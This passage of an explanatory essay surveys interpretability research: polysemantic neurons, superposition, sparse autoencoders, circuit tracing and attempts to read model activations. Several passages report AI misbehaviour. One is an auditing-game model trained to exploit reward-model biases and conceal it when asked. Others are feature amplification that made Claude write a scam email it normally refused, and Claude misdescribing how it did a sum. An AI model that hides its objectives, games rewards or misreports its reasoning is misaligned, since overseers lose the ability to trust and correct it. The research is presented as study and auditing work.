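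If it were true of a large model, developers could still learn its answer to any particular prompt by first running a copy in a closed test environment. But they would have no method that took less computation, and they would need one to cover 10⁵¹⁰⁷ prompts. Some of the model's properties might still be predictable, just as people can predict the temperature at which Weinberg's glass of water will freeze even though nobody can forecast the path of each molecule.

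## Whether single neurons can be read

A developer who monitors every neuron gets a number from each one and must work out what it means. If every neuron responded to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a misspelled word, the developer could label them all, and the complete record would describe what the model computes. From about 2020, many interpretability researchers believed that neurons responded to too many different things for this to work. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped persuade them, wrote that the evidence had been misread.

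### The cat-and-car neuron

InceptionV1 is a Google network from 2014 that recognises objects in pictures. In 2020, a group led by Chris Olah described a neuron in it that activated for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. An engineer who measures such a neuron learns little, because the same reading could mean a cat or a car.

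The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A model has to distinguish a huge number of concepts, but only a few come up in any one text, so concepts that rarely occur together could share neurons without often interfering with each other.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* shows how this could work with two neurons that store five concepts between them. The numbers below come from spacing five concepts evenly around a circle, with activations that can be positive or negative. Each concept in a text adds the numbers in its row to the two activations.

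| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score when the text contains a dog and a heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Rain | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
| Violin | 0.31 | −0.95 | −0.50 |

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the concept's row and adds the two products. If the text contains only a dog, the activations are 1 and 0, dog scores 1, and no other concept scores more than 0.31. If a later neuron discards scores below 0.5, only dog remains. The same cutoff works for each of the other concepts when it appears alone.

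When the text mentions both a dog and a heart, the two neurons' activations are 0.19 and 0.59. Dog and heart score too low to notice, while apple, which isn't in the text, scores 0.62. An apple at 62 percent of its normal strength would produce exactly the same two activations, so an engineer measuring both neurons couldn't tell the two cases apart, however precise her measurements. She would have to look at other signals or at the text.

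Only five of the ten pairs cause this confusion, because neighbours on the circle, such as dog and apple, don't hide each other. How rarely the concepts appear matters more. If each independently appears in one text in 1,000, only 0.4 percent of the texts that contain a given concept also contain another. The arrangement is useless if each appears in one text in three, because the figure is then 80 percent.

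A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as one explanation of it, and gives three others. In the simplest, a network has as many neurons as concepts but doesn't give each concept its own neuron. For example, a dog might set two neurons to 0.7 and 0.7, and an apple might set them to 0.7 and −0.7. The first neuron responds to both, but a later layer can separate dogs from apples perfectly, even when they appear together.

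### The 2023 test on GPT-2 XL

Cammarata launched an effort at OpenAI to have one language model explain the neurons of another. In 2023, OpenAI applied the method to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early model. For each neuron, GPT-4 received passages of text with the neuron's activation listed beside each token, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a passage. The explanation's score measured how closely these predictions followed the real activations.

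This is a hard test of prediction. An explanation such as "words about cats" might match the right passages but score badly because it doesn't indicate which word in each passage produces the strongest response. The score can also be low because GPT-4 explained a simple neuron poorly or couldn't apply a good explanation.

Because the score is a matter of degree, the number of neurons that count as interpreted depends on where researchers set the cutoff. The usual figure is 1.7 percent, or about 5,200 neurons, which HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes as the result on the project's most generous measure. Many researchers moved from studying neurons to training second networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to untangle the activations.

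### A second look at the same neuron

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability research company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. He calls it an informal essay and a working hypothesis. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that people can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights.

Cammarata looked hundreds of times at the images that most activate the cat-and-car neuron, and decided that they shared a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car from certain angles. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, but not to dobermann faces or snail shells, and rounded shapes lower its activation. Cammarata also reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

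The extra images make the V-shape explanation more convincing, because an account based only on cats and cars gives no reason to expect the neuron to respond to a pool table. Cat legs, the third item on the original list, fit less obviously. HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

Cammarata's evidence about the network's last layer is stronger. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons there. He blames the architecture, which he thinks overloaded the later layers, and weak tools that made the result look worse. He finds that 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret in a network with a later, improved architecture but the same model size and training data. If the old network had mixed its concepts simply because it had too few neurons, a new one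 of the same size should have had the same problem. This is a good argument that a shortage of neurons wasn't the cause in that network, but it may not apply to a language model, which has to deal with far more than the objects in a collection of photographs.

#### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata proposes that neurons in language models develop through a process he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts responding during training to new patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to an arbitrary mixture of patterns, although each step followed from the one before.

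In a large commercial model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to Bengali text and to seemingly random strings in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found words containing "pr". Under superposition, unrelated things share a neuron because they rarely appear together. Under recursive generalization, they share one because the network has treated them as similar. If Cammarata is right, a researcher can hope to find that similarity.

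He also went back to GPT-2 XL. Using current AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the difference from 1.7 percent. The definition of success can explain at least part of it, because in 2023 an explanation had to predict how strongly a neuron responded to each token, while in 2026 a neuron had to have one main meaning.

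### What the 90 percent counts

Cammarata's most widely quoted estimate is that roughly 90 percent of the *neuron poles* in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. These estimates come from preliminary audits and depend on the thresholds he chose.

A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. Neurons in many recent models have two poles because they compute two weighted sums of the numbers in the stream, not one. If g and u are these sums, then

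activation = SiLU(g) × u

The SiLU function leaves a large positive number almost unchanged and turns a large negative one into nearly zero, so the first sum works as a gate. When the gate is open, the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on u. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, and adds the result to the stream, so a negative activation in effect subtracts the vector.

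Counting poles separately makes neurons look cleaner than counting whole neurons would. A neuron that responded positively to French and negatively to baseball would have two clean poles but two unrelated meanings. If 90 percent of poles were clean, independently of each other, only 81 percent of neurons would be clean at both poles. This may not matter to someone reading a test point, because the sign of the activation shows which meaning applies.

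Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects to comparing the 90 percent with the 1.7 percent from 2023. The model, the unit and the test all changed. The 70 percent for GPT-2 XL is a fairer comparison because the model is the same, though the test still differs. Mowshowitz considers the work solid and meaningful, but overstated in places. He also quotes an observer who noticed that the most enthusiastic people were OpenAI employees who don't work on interpretability, while specialists such as Leo Gao called the essay fine.

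The imaginary model described earlier has 4 million neurons, and therefore 8 million poles if its neurons are of this type. Even if the estimate is exactly right, nobody would understand two to four percent of them, or 160,000 to 320,000 poles.

### When does a neuron have one meaning?

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, several of the essay's examples still look to him as if they have more than one meaning, and he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

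*The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay sympathetic to Cammarata, gives the invented example of a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. These seem unrelated, but Italy produces all of them. The example is meant to show that a network may group things in ways people don't expect. It also shows why the definition matters, because a determined person can find something in common among almost any six objects. If researchers may search for as long as they like and accept any link they find, they can assign one meaning to almost any neuron.

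Some of the meanings are also complicated. Cammarata describes one neuron as tracking a sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative, and says that neurons for such feelings and social cues are among the most common he has found. His description may accurately capture one concept, or it may combine several.

A stricter test is to write the description first and try it on new inputs. If the Italian label is right, the neuron should respond to Parmesan but not to a Swedish car. A useful control is to run the same procedure on something that shouldn't have a meaning, such as a random mixture of many neurons. If the procedure also finds one main job for most random mixtures, finding one for most neurons is very weak evidence that single neurons can be read.

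Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, includes tests of both kinds. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published it on 10 November 2026. They conclude that neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable units of computation", and compare them with random directions. They use AI agents to write descriptions of neurons, then test the descriptions in several ways, including by simulating the neurons' activations. OpenAI also used simulation in 2023, so the simulation scores are the ones to compare with the earlier 1.7 percent, if the researchers use the same cutoff.

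Tigges and colleagues allow a neuron to have more than one meaning. They trace the small circuits it takes part in and group them into *modes*, so a neuron may have one mode, mostly one, or several. *NeuronScope* (2026) similarly uses AI agents to break a neuron's responses into simple conditions and group these by meaning. One neuron's responses could, for instance, split into a cluster about causes and another about prepositions. Cammarata would treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. A short, complete list of meanings would be nearly as useful to a developer as a single label, as long as the developer could tell from context which meaning applies.

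Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, has a commercial interest in this conclusion because its product is more attractive if researchers can read neurons directly. The most useful check therefore comes from outside the company.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them on its fellowship programme, published such a check on 23 November in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as at what activates it. For example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates in texts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in texts about the Gospels, the fourth of which is traditionally attributed to John. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John". Judged by its inputs alone,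 it is as strange as the cat-and-car neuron, and an earlier automated description based on when it activates doesn't mention John.

They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This supports Cammarata's view that neurons are more orderly than people thought, but the finding is narrower than his, because a neuron that rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once can still contribute different ones on different occasions.

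Whether a neuron is readable depends partly on what the reader wants to know. The John neuron has one meaning for someone asking which token it promotes, but two for a security team watching for hackers. A team monitoring it would see it activate both when a user asks how to crack passwords and when a user asks who wrote the fourth Gospel, and would need to look at other neurons or the conversation to tell which was happening.

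In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Neither use requires a label for every neuron. That trained classifiers usually did better suggests that much of the information a monitor needs is spread over several neurons, even if each one is readable.

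The same seems true of facts. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. If the Dallas example works this way, a researcher might find dozens of readable neurons about Texas, cities and capitals, and still have to work out how they produce "Austin" together.

### The meanings nobody has seen

Nanda's other objection, which the Hindustan Times reports, is that understanding part of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture. For example, Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. Suppose a rare response like this accounts for one in 1,000 of a neuron's strong activations. A researcher who looks at 100 of those activations, chosen at random, has a 90 percent chance of missing it. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once,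 she would need to look at about 3,000. For 4 million neurons, that makes 12 billion examples, far too many for people to read, although AI agents could read a good share of them.

Researchers who focus on strong activations can also miss what the weak ones do. Tigges and colleagues try to find which activations are critical by removing others according to their strength. Part of their paper is about restoring a model's reasoning by putting back "double-negative" activations. These are presumably the ones where both of the neuron's sums are negative and multiply to a small positive number, which would mean that some weak activations matter to the model's reasoning.

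Rare modes and weak activations matter much more to a developer who wants to rule out a behaviour than to someone who wants to know what a neuron usually does. A behaviour that appears once in a million conversations could depend on a mode that is just as rare.

### Ninety-eight billion pairs

Even a complete set of labels would not explain how neurons work together, and HeadTopics reports the objection that full understanding requires knowing how they connect into circuits. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks that together form part of a plan to take over the world, which the two labels alone would not reveal.

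*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simpler case, with three neurons. The first and second together mean cat, the first and third mean chair, and the second and third mean bread. Testing one neuron at a time would reveal none of these meanings. Testing one input at a time would also fail for the AND gate from the previous section, ReLU(x + y − 1). If x and y both start at 0, raising either one to 1 does nothing, but raising both switches the gate on. Removing one neuron at a time can also mislead, because another neuron may be able to do the same job.

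The obvious remedy is to test neurons in pairs. Consider a model with 36 layers of 12,288 neurons, or 442,368 in all. The number of pairs is

442,368 × 442,367 / 2 ≈ 98 billion

A computer running 1,000 tests a second could test each neuron individually in about seven minutes and every pair in three years. Testing the roughly 14 quadrillion groups of three would take more than 450,000 years. The imaginary model with 4 million neurons has 8 trillion pairs, which would take about 250 years to test. These times assume one prompt per test, but a combination may matter only for certain prompts.

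Researchers could narrow down which pairs of neurons to test. The weights show which neurons can strongly influence which others, and most neurons may be nearly inactive at any given moment. If only one in 100 of the 442,368 neurons were strongly active on a particular token, there would be fewer than 10 million active pairs, and testing them would take under three hours.

Cammarata thinks the work gets easier as it proceeds. He compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece limits what the neighbouring pieces can be, and suggests that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about. He thinks a search for "deception" among unlabelled neurons is likely to miss the smaller mechanisms that contribute to it. The comparison is plausible, since a neuron is easier to identify when its input comes from known neurons. But a wrong label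 would mislead anyone trying to explain the neurons next to it. Cammarata also calls his hope that this approach might be most of what researchers need "highly speculative".

A search limited to active pairs will miss combinations that don't occur in the texts researchers have run. If the neurons for pointed objects and socks are strongly active together only in response to a prompt nobody has tried, the search won't find that pair.

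## How much of a large model features and circuits explain

From 2023, many researchers who accepted the superposition hypothesis looked for patterns of activation across a whole layer instead of examining neurons one at a time. They call a pattern a feature if it seems to represent one concept, and they look for circuits made of features as well as neurons. They have used features and circuits to partly explain some answers from commercial language models.

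### How a sparse autoencoder works

To find features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on activations recorded from the model. Its first half, the encoder, turns a list of activations, such as one token's stream, into a much longer list with one number for each feature in a dictionary. Training pushes nearly all of these numbers to zero, and the few that remain are the sparse code. The second half, the decoder, is trained to rebuild the original activations from the code. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. People or other language models name the features afterwards by reading the texts that activate them.

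If x is the original list, the encoder computes the activation of feature number i as

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

This is the calculation that a ReLU neuron performs, with weights wᵢ and a constant bᵢ. Each feature also has a direction dᵢ, a list as long as x that specifies what the feature contributes. The decoder adds these up, together with a fixed list c:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts all these weights to minimise

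loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. The second part is a penalty for using features, weighted by λ. Raising λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features but rebuild the activations less accurately. The formula assumes that every direction has length 1. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, let the lengths vary and multiply each feature activation in the penalty by the length of its direction. Otherwise, training could avoid the penalty by making the feature activations tiny and the directions long.

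The earlier example of two neurons that store five concepts shows what this loss rewards. Suppose the decoder has learned the right direction for each concept, c is zero and λ is 0.1. A text that mentions a dog and a heart produces the activations 0.19 and 0.59, which the autoencoder could describe in several ways:

| Description | Reconstruction error | Charge for features | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
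| No features | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Dog at 1 and heart at 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Apple at 0.62 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The apple has the lowest loss, even though the text doesn't mention an apple. A real stream has thousands of numbers instead of two, so such an exact coincidence is much less likely. But a description can still have the lowest loss without matching the text, because the loss doesn't compare the two.

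The penalty also distorts correct descriptions. For a text about a dog alone, setting the dog feature to 1 gives a loss of 0.1, but setting it to 0.95 gives 0.0975, so training pushes the value slightly too low. Templeton and colleagues think this *shrinkage* significantly harms their autoencoders. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token.

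### The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. Many of the features in the larger autoencoders were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Features left |
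|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

Amodei's figure of more than 30 million features seems to come from the largest dictionary. If so, and if his guess of a billion concepts is right, Anthropic had found about 1 percent of them rather than 3 percent.

On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token. Together they explained at least 65 percent of the variation in the layer's activations, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained.

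Many of the features that did work were impressive. One activated in response to texts about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to a picture of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they amplified this feature and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. Amplifying a feature for scam emails made the model write a scam email, which it normally refused to do. The amplification experiments are better evidence than the labels alone because they show that the features can influence what the model writes.

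Most of the features also did not closely match any single neuron. In a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, 82 percent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers.

The researchers might not have thought to look for some of the features they found. For example, when they asked the model to forget a word, it replied that it had, though it can't forget a word that is still in its input. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the reply. When the researchers set that feature to twice its usual maximum, the model gave the word and said it couldn't forget it. This doesn't establish that the model was in conflict about lying. Templeton and colleagues warn repeatedly that a feature for deception may activate because the model is reading about deception.

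#### What the dictionaries missed

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them. Whether a concept had a feature depended mainly on how often it came up in text. For example, common chemical elements nearly always had one, while rare elements didn't. As a rough rule, a dictionary with a million working features has about a 50 percent chance of containing a concept that occurs once in a million tokens. Researchers would probably need about a billion working features to find a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

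In the imaginary model, whose stream has 10,000 numbers, each feature in such a dictionary would need 10,000 weights in the encoder and another 10,000 in the decoder. A billion features would therefore need 20 trillion weights, more than 160 times as many as the model itself has, and that would cover only one of its 100 layers. Training the autoencoder would also take far more text, because each rare concept would have to appear many times.

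Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that their feature dictionaries were orders of magnitude too small. They expected that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more computing power than training the model had taken, and Anthropic called this cost-prohibitive when it announced the results. The estimate applies to the methods of 2024, and more efficient methods could lower it.

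It isn't clear what a complete dictionary would contain. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary split into two more specific features in the next and eleven in the largest. A model may also represent a borough by combining several general features rather than using one specific feature, so a missing feature doesn't prove that the information is missing. Templeton and colleagues say they don't know how many features there are, how they could tell when they had found them all, or whether finding them all is the right way to frame the problem.

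In June 2024, OpenAI reported a similar effort on GPT-4, using an autoencoder with 16 million features. To test how much the features left out, it ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the real activations. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Such a model can still do a great deal, so the features captured much of what GPT-4 used at that point in the network, but they left out enough to make its predictions substantially worse.

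### Why high scores weren't enough

No researcher can read millions of features, so other language models describe them and test the descriptions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses tests in which one model writes a description of a feature from examples. The model then gets passages with certain tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the marked tokens activate the feature. If it usually judges correctly, the feature gets a high score.

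Heap and colleagues applied this test to Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, after replacing the weights with random numbers. The resulting networks had learned nothing and couldn't predict text. Yet in many cases, especially for the larger models, their features scored almost as well as features from the trained networks. Scores fell to about chance only in a separate control where each token received new random numbers every time it appeared.

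The control suggests why random networks did so well. A random network still gives "bridge" much the same starting activations wherever it appears, and a feature that responds to the word "bridge" is very easy to describe. The high score correctly reflects that the description matches the feature, but it doesn't show that the feature took part in anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues did find a sign of learning in the trained models, where features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In random networks, later-layer features tended to respond to only one or a few.

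Given this result, an average score for millions of features is weak evidence that they describe the model's computation. The evidence for the Golden Gate Bridge feature is stronger, because Anthropic showed that changing it changed the model's answers. Nobody has tested most of the other features in this way. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with those from random networks.

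Dictionaries also vary between training runs. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, with the same data but different random starting weights. Only about 30 percent of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 were shared between runs. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the problems with sparse autoencoders. Each run may be finding a different part of a much longer list of features, which would fit the missing boroughs. Even so, a developer who finds no active feature for deception can't tell whether the concept is missing from the model or only from that dictionary.

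In March 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that a simple probe that read a model's raw activations detected users' harmful requests better than classifiers that used an autoencoder's features. The tests included kinds of request that were absent from the training examples. The team, which had built the Gemma Scope autoencoders, gave autoencoder research a lower priority, although it released a second set of autoencoders later that year.

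Templeton and colleagues had reported something like the opposite. They made simple probes from the few example prompts they had used to find certain features, and these probes were usually worse than the features at changing the model's behaviour. The two results are compatible. A developer with thousands of labelled examples of a harmful request doesn't need a dictionary to find the pattern they share. Features are more useful to someone who has only a few examples or doesn't yet know what to look for, as with the feature for inner conflict.

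### Tracing the steps to an answer

A dictionary describes the activations at one place in the model. To explain what the model does, researchers have to find out how features in one layer produce features in later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to do this for a single prompt and output token. Anthropic's researchers used it to study the output "Austin".

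#### The replacement model

They first replace the model's neurons with the features of a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reconstructs its input, whereas a transcoder takes the stream as it enters an MLP and predicts what the MLP will add. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the predictions for that layer's MLP and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

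The researchers tested how much these features capture by running a smaller, 18-layer research model with the features in place of its neurons. They used prompts that the original model answered correctly but without great confidence. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's only half the time.

Explaining the replacement would therefore often mean explaining a different answer. To prevent this, the researchers build a special version for each prompt. They copy the attention proportions from the original run and hold them fixed. They also add an *error term* wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output, to supply the missing amount. The special version then gives exactly the same output as the original, but this isn't evidence that the features are right, because the error terms make up for whatever the features miss.

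#### The attribution graph

The next step is to draw a graph whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely outputs. An arrow from one node to another shows how much the first contributes to the second:

contribution = activation of the source × weight of the connection

Because the attention proportions are fixed, a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming arrows. In an invented example, a Dallas feature has an activation of 3 and connects to a Texas feature with a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 1.5 to the Texas feature's input. If a feature for states contributes 0.7 and error terms contribute 0.4, the total is 2.6, and the roughly 15 percent that comes from error terms is unexplained. That part can't be traced further back because error terms have no incoming arrows.

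The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. A program removes the nodes with little influence on the output, typically nine out of ten, which reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 percent. For one prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered the researchers' measure of completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. Completeness was 0.58 with 27 nodes, which a person could take in at a glance.

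Researchers then label the remaining features and group them by hand. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers grouped them because only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym.

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, object to this kind of simplification because people can mistake the concepts in the explanation for the model's own, when the person explaining it often supplied them. They contrast it with a simple scoring rule for patients with chest pain, which adds one point for an abnormal heart trace and another for a raised blood marker. An explanation of that rule uses the same categories as the rule itself, so a nurse can say exactly how changing one of them will affect the score. The labels in an attribution graph need testing because they are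 not guaranteed to match the categories the model uses.

#### The intervention tests

The tests take place in the original model. In the Dallas example, the graph contained a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those that promote naming a capital, as expected from the graph. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They had settled the feature labels and groups before running the tests, which partly answers the objection that they were reading their own concepts into the model. They also found evidence of a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

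The results for addition were less clear-cut. To compute 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one set of features to estimate the approximate size of the answer and another to work out its last digit. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, which fit the general account but not the exact prediction. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude wrongly said it had used the method taught in school, carrying the one.

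Some tests of this kind can't fail. When researchers change a feature, they hold activations in a range of layers at chosen values, so the direct effects within that range must match the graph. Changes in the model's final answer are more convincing because the procedure doesn't determine them.

The researchers also used the method to find that Claude sometimes plans a rhyme before writing the line, although they had expected to show that it chooses rhymes only when it reaches the end. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before writing the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated, and they don't know whether Claude hadn't planned the rhymes in the other poems or the transcoder lacked the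 right features.

### Most prompts remain unexplained

Anthropic's researchers estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried in 2025. They say the share is hard to quantify, and they don't define "satisfying". Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the estimate doesn't measure how much of the model the researchers understood.

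The work was also slow, taking a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Each graph explains one output token. If a graph took three hours, explaining every token in a 500-token answer would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. Nobody would need to explain every token, and AI systems may take over much of the reading. A free library, *circuit-tracer*, now lets anyone build and test these graphs on open models that already have a trained transcoder, but the graphs still leave out parts of the explanation.

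The graph's largest omission is attention. It treats the attention proportions as given, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude when the Second World War ended and offered three answers, with 1945 as option B. The graph for the reply "B" showed little more than that the model chose B because of a feature that follows the token "B". It left out how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. They found many prompts for which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

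Error terms can also hide the explanation. In one example, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. The transcoder's training data probably contained very little text like that. This weakness matters because people trying to get round a model's safeguards often write prompts that don't look like ordinary text.

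A graph can also describe a mechanism that the model doesn't use. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of the same small changes in the special version and in the original model. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical. The discrepancies grew over more layers, especially in the size of the effects. The transcoder's design probably contributes to the mismatch. When the researchers traced a prompt about Copenhagen with a separate transcoder for each layer, they found features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features at the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read but may have removed a real part of the computation.

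These figures describe the tools of March 2025, and the one-quarter figure could be higher today. It could also be lower for ordinary use, because the researchers tested short prompts and real conversations are much longer. Anthropic says both the method and the way people interpret its results would have to improve before the method could cover the thousands of words in a modern model's written reasoning.

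### A search for a planted objective

Developers may not need to explain every step of a model's computation to find out whether something is wrong with it. In 2025, Anthropic tested this with an auditing game. One group of researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover it.

The hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward models used in training. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers so that training can favour high-scoring ones. The researchers gave the language model documents about supposed biases in these scores, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases, including some it had encountered only in the documents. When asked directly, it tended not to reveal what it was doing.

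Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, as a customer would, and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches through the training data. Anthropic reports that it used interpretability tools to find features for appeasing these biases.

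The result shows that auditors with more access can find a problem that a model conceals, even without a full explanation of the model. It is much weaker evidence that internal signals are useful, because the winning teams also had the training data, which contained documents describing the biases, and no team had the weights without the data. Only one team was limited to prompts, so its failure could also have been partly bad luck. The documents were in the data because Anthropic's researchers had given the model the objective on purpose. A harmful tendency that arises by accident might leave no such documents.

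The teams also knew there was something to find. An auditor inspecting a new commercial model has to decide when to stop looking, and the game doesn't help with that decision.

### Descriptions in sentences

A feature's label is usually a word or short phrase, which may be too little to describe what is happening in a layer. Several newer methods train a language model to describe activations in words. LatentQA, one of the methods Barez and colleagues survey, fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about another model's activations.

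Natural language autoencoders, introduced in 2026, reconstruct activations from sentences. One language model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training favours descriptions that bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original. For the Dallas prompt, a useful description might mention Texas and a question about a state capital. Anyone can read it without looking up hundreds of features.

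Reconstruction provides a built-in check, because a description with no information about the activation would be useless for rebuilding it. However, the check applies to the description as a whole, so a description with a false detail among several true ones could still help. The choice of words could also convey information that the second model has learned to use but a human reader would miss. As with a probe, successful reconstruction doesn't show that later layers use the information.

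Researchers could test that last point by editing the description. If they changed "Texas" to "California", rebuilt the activation from the new text and put it back into the model, an answer of "Sacramento" would be evidence that the description had captured something the model uses. The test still wouldn't explain how earlier layers had arrived at Texas. The describer is also a large language model, so its users rely on a model they don't fully understand to interpret another model's activations.

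In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues published a paper that relates language models to *global workspace theory*, the psychologist Bernard Baars's account of human consciousness. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once, mostly unconsciously. At any moment, a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all the processes can use it.

If a model has something like this workspace, a developer could learn a lot about what the model is working on by reading a small part of its activations. But according to the theory, most processing happens outside the workspace. A reading of the workspace might include "Texas" but omit the steps that retrieved it, and it would miss anything harmful that a specialised process did without sending it to the workspace. A developer can use such a reading without deciding whether the theory applies to consciousness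 in models.

### Partial or complete understanding

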